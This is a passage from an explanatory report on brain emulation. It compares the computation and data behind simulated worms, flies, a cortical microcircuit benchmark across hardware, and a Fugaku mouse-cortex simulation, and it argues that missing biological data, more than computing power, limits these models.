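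Simulating the surroundings can take even more computation than simulating the body. *From decision to action*, a study of frog tadpoles, used Sibernetic to give a model of the tadpole's nervous system a body to move. In a later study, *Beyond locomotion*, the tadpole consists of 14,141 particles and its tank holds 33,684,488 particles of water, so water makes up over 99.9% of the particles.

### How much of the worm's behaviour comes from its neurons

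Sibernetic's simulated worm moves much like a real one. It crawls at 0.13 to 0.15 mm per second, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for real worms. When swimming, it bends from side to side about 1.8 times a second, compared with 1.74 for real worms in the laboratory. It can also make an omega turn, curling round until its head nearly touches its tail.

This is good evidence for the body but not for the nervous system. In the joined model described in *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018), somebody sets the neurons' activity by hand. The program works out how the muscles respond and passes the result to the body. The body sends no signals back, so the simulated worm cannot sense that it has touched something or bent too far. Sarma and colleagues, who include the project's leaders, call the level of detail "inadequate for biological research".

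The project has since written plans for a return path, but its joint simulations are still modest. OpenWorm's roadmap lists a joint run of neurons and body as a completed milestone, and that run covers 15 ms of movement. A crawling worm takes about 2.7 seconds to complete one wave of its body, so 15 ms is roughly half a percent of a wave, during which the worm advances about two thousandths of a millimetre. OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists crawling as the only behaviour the project simulates today.

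In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (Nature Computational Science, 2024), Zhao and colleagues instead put most of the detail into the neurons of their model, BAAIWorm. It simulates the 136 neurons that matter most for sensing and locomotion, each as a compartment model with its own shape and ion channels. The wiring follows the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons was correlated in about the same way as in real worms.

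The body is much simpler than Sibernetic's. Palyanov and Khayrulin, who discuss it as an alternative to their own model, describe it as a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 984 corners and 96 muscles. At each time step, the program finds a permissible shape for each tetrahedron separately, then finds the corner positions that best fit all the shapes together. This method stays stable however far the body bends, so the program can take much longer time steps than Sibernetic. The simulated body runs in real time at 30 frames per second.

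The model calculates thrust and drag on the worm's surface from the surface's motion, without simulating the surrounding water. This is a reasonable approximation for a worm because, at its size and speed, water behaves like thick syrup. The worm stops almost as soon as it stops pushing, and its earlier movements barely affect the current flow, so its present motion is enough to determine the force. The model omits the fluid inside the worm and the pressure that fluid exerts.

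Because the body takes little compute to simulate, Zhao and colleagues can include the feedback between the worm's movement and what it senses. A chemical that attracts the worm spreads through the simulated surroundings, and its concentration at the worm's position drives the sensory neurons. Their activity passes through the network to the muscles, which move the worm to a position where the concentration is different. The simulated worm approaches the source in a zigzag, as real worms do.

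The neurons probably take most of this model's computing time. With 20 compartments each, 136 neurons would need about $3 \times 10^9$ FLOP per simulated second. If each tetrahedron takes 10,000 FLOP per frame, which is a generous guess, the body needs $10^9$. An ordinary computer can handle both. Zhao and colleagues have thus shown that a worm's brain, body and surroundings can interact using thousands of times less computation than Sibernetic, though their model doesn't simulate the fluid's motion.

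An even simpler body, a two-dimensional model by Boyle, Berri and Cohen, has about 150 variables and runs in seconds on one processor, but it cannot roll over. OpenWorm uses it for quick checks of the nervous system. The project also wants to add a mesh body like that of Zhao and colleagues, and to train a neural network to predict the particles' behaviour a thousand times faster than Sibernetic calculates it. If that works, the body would run at about five times real-time speed, and it would be a simulation in the strict sense rather than an emulation.

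### A fly's brain on a laptop

The fruit fly has over four hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its brain is the largest with a complete connectome. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned that connectome into a working model of over 127,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

The model is very simple. Every cell is the same leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that is the same throughout the brain. Whether a connection excites or inhibits depends on which transmitter the sending neuron probably uses. The model has no learning and no background activity, so no neuron fires until somebody stimulates the brain.

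The model nevertheless made predictions that the team could test on living flies. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. They also activated simulated neurons in the feeding region to see which ones triggered the motor neurons of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then used light to activate the corresponding cells in real flies and watched whether the proboscis came out. The results largely matched the predictions. In the model, stimulating touch-sensitive neurons on the antennae also activated a small group of cells that biologists had already linked to antennal grooming.

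Running such a model takes little computation. With a step of 0.1 ms and four FLOP per update, 127,000 neurons need $5 \times 10^9$ FLOP per simulated second. If every neuron fired once a second, delivering the spikes would add only $5 \times 10^7$. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) allows for more elaborate neurons that each need 1 to 10 million operations a second, which would bring the total to between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$. Schons writes that a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain. At four FLOP per update, simulating the fly's whole brain takes about three thousand times less arithmetic than simulating the worm's body as particles.

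Such a crude model works partly because it is used to answer narrow questions. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons a taste signal would reach, and for that the wiring may matter more than the exact behaviour of each cell. It also helps that fly neurons mostly communicate by spikes, which suits an integrate-and-fire model. In *C. elegans*, however, only a few neurons seem to spike, and the motor neurons are thought to send signals that rise and fall smoothly.

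The model brain's silence at rest is a serious limitation because inhibition can suppress only the activity that the experimenter has just caused. The model also has no hunger, so it should respond to sugar the same way every time, whereas a real fly that has just eaten may ignore it. These omissions are tolerable in a model of a circuit, but a simulated animal that has to decide for itself what to do next would need both background activity and internal states such as hunger.

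### Flies that walk and fly in almost nothing

The two main models of the fly's body come from other groups. Both represent the fly as rigid parts connected by joints, like a robot, which is reasonable for an animal with a hard outer shell. Most of their savings in computation come from simplifying the surroundings.

NeuroMechFly v2, which Wang-Chen and colleagues published in 2024, is mainly a walking fly. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built one that also flies. They do not simulate the air. At each step, the program calculates lift and drag on the wings from how they are moving at that moment, using formulas of the general form

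$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \rho \, C A v^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ the area of the wing, $v$ its speed and $C$ a coefficient that depends on its angle. This takes a few dozen operations. Simulating the air in a cube one centimetre wide, in cells of a tenth of a millimetre, would mean updating a million cells at every step, and a fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so there would have to be thousands of steps in each second.

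The approximation is riskier for a fly than for a worm, because each wing stroke leaves eddies in the air that the next stroke may run into, and the formulas leave out these eddies. The formulas are good enough for the simulated fly to follow the flight paths of real flies, but a study of how flies exploit their own wake would need to simulate the airflow itself.

Flies can walk up walls because their feet stick to surfaces. Both models replace the pads and fluid on the feet with a force that pulls a foot towards whatever it touches, and the controller can switch this force on and off as the fly steps. NeuroMechFly v2 divides the view from each eye into about 700 patches, one for each facet of a real fly's eye, and averages the light in each. The flying model uses a pair of small, low-resolution cameras. Neither simulates the optics or chemistry of an eye. An odour in NeuroMechFly v2 can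 be as simple as a number that decreases with distance from its source.

For emulation, what produces the movement matters more than any of this. Vaxenburg and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train artificial neural networks to control the body, rewarding them for moving as flies do in recordings. NeuroMechFly v2 walks using rhythm generators and rules that engineers modeled on biology. In one demonstration, a visual network based on the fly's connectome helps it follow another fly, but the legs still depend on the engineered controller. The walking and flying are therefore simulated rather than emulated.

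Connecting the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to one of these bodies looks like the obvious next step, and Schons mentions plans to connect NeuroMechFly to neurons. The computing is easy, but the connection is difficult because the Shiu model covers only the brain. The motor neurons for the legs and wings are in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The brain sends commands to the cord through about 1,300 descending neurons.

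A simulated fly that walks up to a drop of sugar and feeds can look impressive even if its connectome does little to control its movement. The firing rates of a few descending neurons could be read as commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left" and passed to a trained or hand-written controller. The brain model would then only select from a handful of commands whose meanings a person had assigned, and the controller would coordinate the six legs without using the fly's wiring. One test of such a demonstration is to shuffle the brain model's connections at random and leave everything else unchanged. If the fly still walks convincingly, its walking does not depend on the connectome.

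Zanichelli and colleagues report that connectomes now exist for the nerve cord of both sexes and for the entire central nervous system of a male. A modeller could therefore trace the wiring from the eye to the leg muscles. The wiring alone would not show how strongly each muscle responds or how the sensors in the joints signal back.

### Why the worm is still unconvincing

Schons quotes a common jibe that nobody can hope to simulate anything bigger when there is still no convincing digital worm, even though we have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. He largely agrees that the digital worms are unconvincing. He writes that the behaviour of both OpenWorm and BAAIWorm "remains limited and often inaccurate", though he thinks both projects are remarkable given how little money they had.

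The worm's wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate its nervous system. It came from five worms, including a larva and a male, and lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It does not give the strength of each synapse or, in most cases, whether it excites or inhibits, and it does not show how neurons respond to the signals they receive. To find that out, biologists have to measure the neurons' ion channels, usually by sealing a fine glass pipette onto a cell. Sarma and colleagues found that such measurements existed for only a small minority of the worm's channels, so the OpenWorm project had to borrow values from similar channels in other species. Its model still gives all 302 neurons the same generic Hodgkin-Huxley parameters.

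Recordings of neural activity could make up for some of this, since a modeller can adjust unknown values until the model behaves like the animal. The worm is transparent, and Atanas and colleagues filmed the activity of about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 freely moving worms, in 16-minute sessions at 1.7 pictures a second. A simulation with a step of 0.1 ms takes nearly 6,000 steps between pictures, with no data to check them against. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once.

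Recording neurons' activity is also not enough to show which neurons drive which. If two neurons always become active together, the first may drive the second, or a third may drive both, and models with either arrangement can fit the recording equally well. Telling these models apart requires intervening on the neurons. Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on neurons one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of all those possible in a worm. The signals often took routes that one would not have predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

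Many of these molecules are neuropeptides, small proteins that can alter a neuron's behaviour for seconds to hours. The worm has over 300, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. Models mostly leave them out because data are missing on when each neuron releases which peptide, how far it spreads and what it does on arrival. Including them would take little computing power. Tracking 300 concentrations at each of 302 neurons, a hundred times a second, would take 9 million updates per simulated second, and Sibernetic performs more than five hundred times as many for its particles.

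Simeon and colleagues (2024) provide some more direct evidence that data are the limit. They left out biological detail and trained ordinary artificial neural networks to predict the activity of worm neurons, using recordings from 284 animals. The networks could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. For one type of network, doubling the amount of training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57, so more recordings would probably have helped further. Prediction of this kind isn't emulation, but it shows that a model can lack data even when it has enough computing power.

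The strongest counterargument is that slow simulations make it harder to use the available data. Simulating 200 seconds of behaviour in OpenWorm's worm takes half a day, so testing a thousand values of one parameter, one after another, would take more than a year. The new version of Sibernetic is meant to reduce this problem by calculating gradients, which indicate how a small change in each physical parameter would alter the worm's movement. One run forwards and one backwards can then replace many separate trials. So far, its developers have used gradients mainly to make the new version agree with the old one.

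Processors limit this worm mainly because its builders simulate the fluid. BAAIWorm's body runs in real time, and its behaviour is still limited. A slow body also doesn't explain why the neurons have generic parameters, and faster fitting would help only if there were data to fit them to. OpenWorm's plan for testing the model requires a correlation above 0.5 between the simulated connections among neurons and those that Randi and colleagues measured. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so a model could pass and still get much of the worm's nervous system wrong.

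The fly has a better connectome than the worm but similar gaps in its data. Schons estimates that about 1% of its neurons have been recorded at once, while Zanichelli and colleagues mention recordings of tens of thousands of cells, which would be a much larger share. By either figure, any one experiment leaves most of the brain unobserved, and the recordings and the connectome come from different flies.

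Tracing the wiring has become much cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But an hour of recorded neural activity still costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Simulating an hour in the life of OpenWorm's worm costs less. It takes 180 hours of computing, or about $450 if a suitable graphics processor rents for two or three dollars an hour.

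## One square millimetre of cortex, run as fast as possible

The mammalian cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface has fewer neurons than a fly's brain but several times as many synapses. In 2014 Potjans and Diesmann combined the results of about a dozen experimental studies into a model of such a patch, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 300 million synapses. The model has since become the standard speed test for machines and programs that simulate spiking neurons. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, reduced this to 44 milliseconds.

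The neurons form four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. The program connects neurons at random, with a probability that depends on their populations. An average neuron has 3,880 synapses within the patch and fires 3.2 times a second. It also receives spikes from outside the patch, about 12,800 a second for an excitatory neuron in the upper layers (Lindqvist and Podobas, 2024, *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*). Many runs replace these spikes with a constant current, which reduces computation without changing the statistics of the activity.

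The model is hard to simulate for its size. Larger networks are necessarily less densely connected, as Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, so they are easier to simulate relative to their size. Because the model's connections are random, engineers also cannot reduce communication by keeping connected neurons on the same chip. In other ways the model is easy to simulate, because its neurons are about as simple as spiking neurons get and its synapses never change.

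### Four phases, ten thousand times a second

The model advances in steps of 0.1 ms. Schöfmann and colleagues divide the work into a cycle of four phases, which many processor cores carry out together:

1. Update: each core advances its own neurons by one step and notes which of them have crossed the threshold. In the whole network, about 77,169 × 3.2 × 0.0001 ≈ 25 neurons do so.
2. Collocate: the cores pack the identity numbers of those 25 neurons into short lists, so that they don't have to send thousands of entries for silent neurons.
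3. Communicate: the cores exchange the lists.
4. Deliver: for every neuron on a list, a core looks up which of its own neurons receive the spike and adds the weight of each synapse to the target's input. With 3,880 targets per spike, this makes about 96,000 deliveries.

A spike doesn't take effect immediately, so each neuron has a ring of $D$ slots in memory, one for each of the next $D$ steps. If a spike arrives at step $t$ through a synapse with a delay of $d$ steps, the core adds the weight to slot

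$$(t + d) \bmod D.$$

When the simulation reaches that slot, the neuron takes in the sum and the program clears the slot for reuse. The shortest delay in the model is a single step, so the cores have to exchange spikes at every step, 10,000 times per simulated second.

The simulation requires very little arithmetic. At four FLOP per update and one per delivery, a step takes about 400,000 FLOP and a simulated second takes $4 \times 10^9$. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, has a nominal capacity of about $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s, enough to run the model 20,000 times faster than real time. The fastest published run on that card is less than four times faster than real time. Even if the true FLOP count were ten times higher, the card would spend nearly all its time on something other than arithmetic.

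Apart from arithmetic, the simulation spends most of its time fetching data. When a core updates neurons, it goes through them in order, so the hardware can fetch the next one in advance. When it delivers a spike, it has to find the spiking neuron's synapses, which could be anywhere in two gigabytes or more of memory, and then find the neurons they target. Ordinary memory often takes a hundred nanoseconds or more to return data, and a modern core could do hundreds of additions in that time.

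An experiment by Kurth and colleagues shows the effect of this delay. They ran the model on a computer with 128 cores, in which every four cores share one cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. They gave each of the first 32 cores its own cache, and the speed rose more than in proportion to the number of cores. When they added a 33rd core, which had to share a cache, the whole simulation became slower.

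### From twenty times too slow to twenty times too fast

The table gives the main results. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) collected those up to 2023 in *Constructive community race*. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

| Year | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Energy per synaptic event, nanojoules | What the energy figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4,400 to 5,900 | Whole machine |
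| 2018 | 12 ordinary computers | 2.5 | 9,900 | Computers |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 600 | Whole machine, with fans and network switch |
| 2022 | 2 ordinary computers | 0.53 | 480 | Computers |
| 2023 | 1 graphics card | 0.27 | 74 | Workstation |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 programmable chips | 0.05 | 48 | Circuit boards, with their memory |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore processors | 0.044 | 13 | Processors only |

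SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic computer with many small, slow cores. Its network copies short messages to many destinations, much as a neuron's output fibre branches to reach many synapses. Its designers in Manchester intended it to run in real time with steps of 1 ms. The microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 ms, and the first full-scale run needed 2 ms of wall-clock time for each one (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*). Each core updated its own neurons and processed the spikes arriving for them. Giving each core fewer neurons would not have helped much, because nearly as many spikes would still have arrived.

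Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, reached real time on the same chips by dividing the work between cores. One core updated 64 neurons, which took about 70 of the available 100 microseconds, while three others received the spikes for them. A receiving core needed 3.55 microseconds per spike, so it could handle about 25 in a step and discarded the rest. The simulation lost between 0.8% and 3% of its synaptic events this way, but the statistics of its activity stayed close to those of a reference run. It never fell behind real time in runs of 12 hours, and a robot's controller may need that reliability. The losses are tolerable in a random network that researchers judge by its averages, but they would be more worrying in an emulation where a particular spike might matter.

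Ordinary computers overtook SpiNNaker soon afterwards. Kurth and colleagues ran the microcircuit 1.5 times faster than real time on a single computer, using the program NEST, which they had not tailored to this model. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues reached about four times real time in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (2022), using an IBM machine with several hundred chips whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. Their program avoided most of the waiting for memory by regenerating the synapses from random seeds whenever it needed them, instead of storing them.

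The neuroAIx cluster also consists of programmable chips, but it stores every synapse. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (*neuroAIx-Framework*, 2023) gave each chip its own circuits for routing spikes and fetching synapses, and wired the boards so that a spike reaches any other board in at most two hops. The cluster ran the model at 20.4 times real-time speed. Changing the neuron model on such a machine can require redesigning the circuits, which takes far longer than recompiling a program.

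The current record was set on hardware designed mainly for machine learning. A Graphcore processor has 1,472 cores, each with 624 kilobytes of adjacent memory, all of which the core can access equally quickly. Four processors have just enough memory for the whole microcircuit. Schöfmann and colleagues arranged their 5,888 cores in a grid with 16 rows and 368 columns. Each core stores the synapses that run from one group of neurons, set by its row, to another group, set by its column. It therefore has to look through only a sixteenth of the spikes. Even so, delivering spikes remained the slowest phase and updating the neurons the fastest, partly because the load is uneven. They estimate that the busiest thread (each core runs six) has almost seven times as many deliveries as the average one, and all the others have to wait for it.

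### What the energy figures leave out

A machine that finishes a simulation sooner often uses less energy, because it draws power for less time. But a slower machine can use less energy if its power draw is low enough. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) describes tests in which a low-power ARM processor used a third of the energy of an Intel one but took five times as long.

The energy column in the table falls by a factor of several hundred, partly because some figures cover less of the hardware. The 2019 SpiNNaker figure includes all the energy drawn from the wall socket, about three quarters of which the machine would have used while switched on and idle. The Graphcore figure excludes the host computer, so Graphcore's real advantage over neuroAIx is probably smaller than the table's factor of 3.6. Lindqvist and Podobas estimate an even lower 9 nanojoules for a single programmable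 chip running slightly faster than real time, but their figure covers only the chip's logic.

All of these machines are far less efficient than a brain. Senk and colleagues give a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule) per synaptic event in nature, which means the Graphcore processors use between 17,000 and 700,000 times as much energy per event.

### One microsecond for everything

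Modellers would like to simulate the microcircuit a hundred times faster than real time. With steps of 0.1 ms, the clock time available for each step is then

$$\tau = 0.01 \times 0.1\ \text{ms} = 1\ \text{microsecond}.$$

The machine has to complete all four phases within that microsecond. The Graphcore run takes 4.4 microseconds per step. A graphics card needs at least 2.5 microseconds just to start a new piece of work. GeNN, the program behind the 2023 result, starts four per step, which takes at least 10 microseconds, so it could not go much beyond ten times real time even if the calculations took no time. In a cluster of ordinary computers, one message takes about half a microsecond over a modern connection and five microseconds over an older one.

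Adding processors can slow a simulation down. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four Graphcore processors to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. Each core had half as much to do, but the extra communication added two microseconds more than the lighter load saved, so each step took 6.4 microseconds. Zenke and Gerstner's formula predicts this kind of slowdown. Four processors may already be too many, but this experiment can't settle that because the model doesn't fit into three. A model with more calculation per neuron could still run faster on a larger machine.

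Kauth and colleagues directly measured the lower limit that communication sets on step time by shrinking the network while keeping the same hardware. Their 35 boards take 4.9 microseconds per step with the full microcircuit, and still take 3.0 microseconds with only 77 neurons, a thousandth of the network. Messages between boards need around 0.8 microseconds, and the boards must synchronize twice per step. A single board with 77 neurons doesn't need to exchange messages with others and runs at 124 times real time. This meets the modellers' target, but the network is too small to be of interest.

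Senk and colleagues consider a hundredfold speedup plausible for programmable chips. They extrapolate from the trend in ordinary processors, where halving the size of a chip's features has made the simulation about four times faster. They add that communication would have to keep up. This condition seems the weaker part of the argument, because smaller transistors do not make signals travel through cables any faster. Fitting the whole model onto fewer, larger chips looks more promising.

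Lengthening the model's shortest delay would also allow more time between exchanges. If that delay were 0.8 ms, as in Zenke and Gerstner's network, the machine would have eight microseconds between exchanges at a hundred times real time. But modellers chose the finer resolution because spikes reach nearby neurons very quickly.

BrainScaleS, a neuromorphic system from Heidelberg, doesn't use time steps. Each of its neurons is an analogue circuit whose voltage physically follows the equations, about 10,000 times faster than in a living cell. But each wafer has a fixed number of synapses, 43 million, which is a seventh of what the microcircuit needs, so only a thinned-out version of the model has run on it.

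### How long learning takes

A simulation that runs in real time is fast enough to control a robot, which can't use a brain that runs ahead of its body. It is too slow for studying how a brain learns, because lasting changes in synapses build up over hours and days, and development takes longer. According to *Building on models*, neuroAIx began when neuroscientists told engineers that they needed simulations faster than real time for this purpose.

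Simulating one day of learning would have taken 20 days at the speed SpiNNaker reached in 2018. At real time it takes a day, so trying thirty learning rules one after another takes a month. At the record speed of 22.7 times real time, a day of learning takes 63 minutes, and at a hundred times real time it would take 14. Running several simulations in parallel helps with independent trials, but it can't speed up one continuous course of learning, because each day starts from the synapses as the previous day left them. If a copied brain had to learn for twenty years, as a person does, it would need about ten and a half months even at the record speed.

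None of the record runs included learning, which would slow them down. Each changed weight has to be written back to memory, adding to the traffic that already limits delivery. Learning would also rule out shortcuts such as regenerating synapses from random seeds, which leaves nowhere to store changed weights. The benchmark does not penalize programs for lacking this storage. Senk and colleagues report that its accuracy measures stay the same even when a program replaces the individual weights with their average. The Graphcore program does store every weight, but it fixes the size of its data before a run starts, so a network that grows new synapses would need spare room in a memory that the present model nearly fills.

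## A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

Compartment models take far more computation than the microcircuit's point neurons, and simulations that use them have long been slow. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists one from 2000 with detailed Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. It took 2.5 hours to simulate two seconds, which is 4,500 times slower than real time. The 2006 run on Blue Gene, which had many more but simpler neurons, was 5,942 times slower than real time.

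### Blue Brain

Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with a supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to simulate a rodent brain cell by cell, and eventually a human one. In 2009 he told a TED audience that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years.

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of just under a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a two-week-old rat. The model has about 31,000 neurons of 55 anatomical types and 37 million synapses. There are 3,025 possible pairings of a sending and a receiving type, and experimenters had recorded from only a small number of them. The team therefore filled the volume with reconstructed cells, found places where one cell's axon (its output fibre) passed close to another's dendrite, and removed candidate contacts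 until the rest agreed with the available counts. The simulated tissue reproduced the results of several experiments that the team had not used to build it.

Many neuroscientists thought the effort was premature. In 2014 several hundred of them signed an open letter criticizing the Human Brain Project, a European programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros that Markram had helped to create. A common complaint about the model itself was that it did not learn or perform tasks, as a cortex does. Its match with recorded activity is also limited evidence that the detail is needed, because the microcircuit of Potjans and Diesmann produces realistic firing rates with point neurons, which have no dendrites.

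The project later extended the model to eight regions of rat somatosensory cortex, with 4.2 million neurons, and added artificial input to stand in for the rest of the brain. A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* noted that outsiders can get only part of the model. The reviewer also wrote that most of the limitations from the previous round of review remained, although the revised paper acknowledges them better.

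Simulated dendrites are clearly useful for testing laboratory methods. An electrode picks up currents that flow in and out along the whole length of nearby cells, which a point neuron can't represent because it has no length. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), Laquitaine and colleagues used a model built on the Blue Brain framework to generate artificial electrode recordings. They knew when every simulated neuron had fired, so researchers can use the recordings to check the software that assigns spikes to cells.

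### Nine million neurons on Fugaku

*Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation* (Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, Japan's largest supercomputer. The model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who led the American side of the project, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. He added that slowdowns of thousands of times relative to real time are not uncommon for such detailed models, even much smaller ones.

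Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *CerebroSim* that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes and reached an estimated 7.31 × $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. The whole machine has a nominal speed of 442 × $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so the program used about 1.8% of the capacity of its nodes. This low share is not surprising, because the nominal speed assumes that every core performs the same operation on a row of numbers at once. That suits calculations for ion channels better than those for a neuron's branching tree, where the voltage in each segment depends on its neighbours.

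If the speed and the slowdown factor describe the same run, a simulated second took

$$7.31 \times 10^{15} \times 32 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about 26 billion FLOP per neuron. Nine million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with a step of 0.1 ms would need $3.6 \times 10^{11}$, excluding synapses. By this estimate, biological detail multiplied the arithmetic by roughly 650,000.

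At 26 billion FLOP per neuron per simulated second, 86 billion neurons would need $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s to run in real time. This lies between the two readings of the 2008 roadmap's electrophysiology row, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences offset each other. With 300 compartments per neuron, a human brain would have about one-fortieth as many compartments as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, but each compartment on Fugaku took between nine and ninety times as much computation as they allowed. The estimate also applies the figure for cortical neurons to the whole brain, although most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that should need fewer compartments.

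Detailed neurons make communication less of a problem. Each neuron has about 2,900 synapses, so at one spike per second, delivering spikes takes a few thousand FLOP, compared with 26 billion for simulating the neuron itself. Processors therefore spend far longer calculating between exchanges than they do in the microcircuit, and adding more processors continues to shorten the run. Feng and colleagues report that the simulation showed strong scaling to more than 150,000 nodes.

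The Fugaku run is close to the limit of how much extra cores can speed it up. Fugaku has 48 cores per node, and each core had only one or two neurons to calculate. To go much faster on such a machine, a program would have to divide single neurons between cores, which would then have to exchange voltages at every step. Graphics processors are better suited to this. Neulite, the program used for the Fugaku run, now has a version for graphics processors that gives each neuron 16 threads. In a simulation of 8,192 neurons on a desktop computer, it ran 16 times faster than the version for ordinary processors.

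Arkhipov expects that a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku, meaning that the machine has enough memory for it. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of the macaque brain's activity would take about six hours. At the same rate, one second of activity in the human cortex, which GeekWire puts at 21 billion neurons, would take 21 hours on a machine of the same speed with enough memory.

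### What came from mice and what did not

The model is based on two datasets from the Allen Institute. The Cell Types Database contains the shapes of individual neurons and recordings of how they respond to injected current. The Connectivity Atlas shows which brain regions send fibres to which others. Neither records which of the 9 million neurons connects to which, and no laboratory has yet mapped a whole mouse cortex at that resolution.

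The program fills the gap with rules and random numbers. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* describes the released software, in which a modeller specifies which populations connect and the program picks the exact positions of the synapses at random. The version for Fugaku may have differed in some respects. Because the simulated cortex is wired statistically rather than copied from a particular mouse, it could not contain any particular animal's memories even if everything else about it were right.

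Each neuron is also simpler than its hundreds of compartments suggest. Neulite's *Publication* page lists the "perisomatic" model among the features of the Fugaku run. This type of model keeps the real shape of the dendrites but puts the main ion channels around the cell body and replaces the real axon with a short artificial one. The Japanese version of the University of Electro-Communications' announcement describes 15 types of channel and a calcium concentration that changes as current flows. But dendrites with few active channels mostly pass signals on in weakened form. Real dendrites can also produce their own electrical spikes, which are one of the main reasons to think a neuron's shape matters.

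The model's synapses do not change with experience, and Arkhipov says it also lacks neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He says better models would need much more data than exist. The Allen Institute describes the activity as that of a cortex in its resting state. An older model of the mouse's primary visual cortex had only 230,000 neurons, but it received simulated signals from the eye. *Bio-realistic multiscale modeling of cortical circuits* reports that its firing rates and preferences for the direction of movement matched recordings from living mice on several measures. Matching recordings is better evidence that a model works like cortex than its size is. Arkhipov presents the Fugaku run as a test of what computers can handle and does not claim that the model works like cortex.

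### The cost of fitting

To simulate a detailed neuron, modellers must choose how many ion channels of each type to put in each part of its membrane. Experimenters can rarely measure these numbers directly, so modellers search for values that make the simulated cell respond like the recorded one. In 2007 Druckmann and colleagues introduced a widely used form of evolutionary search. The program simulates a population of candidate cells and compares features such as spike rate and spike width with the recording. It then produces the next generation by mixing and altering the best candidates.

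Fitting one cell takes 500,000 simulated seconds, assuming 500 candidates, 100 generations and ten seconds of stimulation for each candidate (invented but reasonable values). At the speed of the Fugaku run, this would occupy one core for about 145 days, or a thousand cores for three and a half hours. That is practical for a library of a few hundred cells, which is why models reuse the same fitted cells many times. Fitting each of the 9 million neurons separately would occupy the whole machine for 185 days. Running 50,000 trials of the whole network would take just as long, and a search over billions of connection strengths would need far more trials. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of the computation needed to run a simulation don't include any of this fitting.

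Differentiable simulators reduce the number of trials by calculating gradients, as the new version of Sibernetic does for the worm's body. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) used machine-learning software to build *Jaxley*, a differentiable simulator for detailed neurons. They fitted detailed cell models to recordings of voltage and calcium, sometimes with orders of magnitude less effort than earlier methods. They also trained a 100,000-parameter network of detailed neurons to recognize images.

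The backward run that produces the gradients needs memory because it uses the states from the forward run. If each neuron has 300 compartments with ten four-byte numbers in each, storing the 10,000 steps of one simulated second takes 120 megabytes per neuron, or more than a thousand terabytes for 9 million neurons. Programs can save only some of the states and recalculate the others as needed, which reduces memory use but increases running time.

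When several models fit the data, as with the worm recordings, gradients do not help determine which one is right. In 2004 Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives a lobster's stomach, and over 400,000 produced the right kind of rhythm, even though their ion channels and synapses were very different. Two models that match every recording may still respond differently to a drug.

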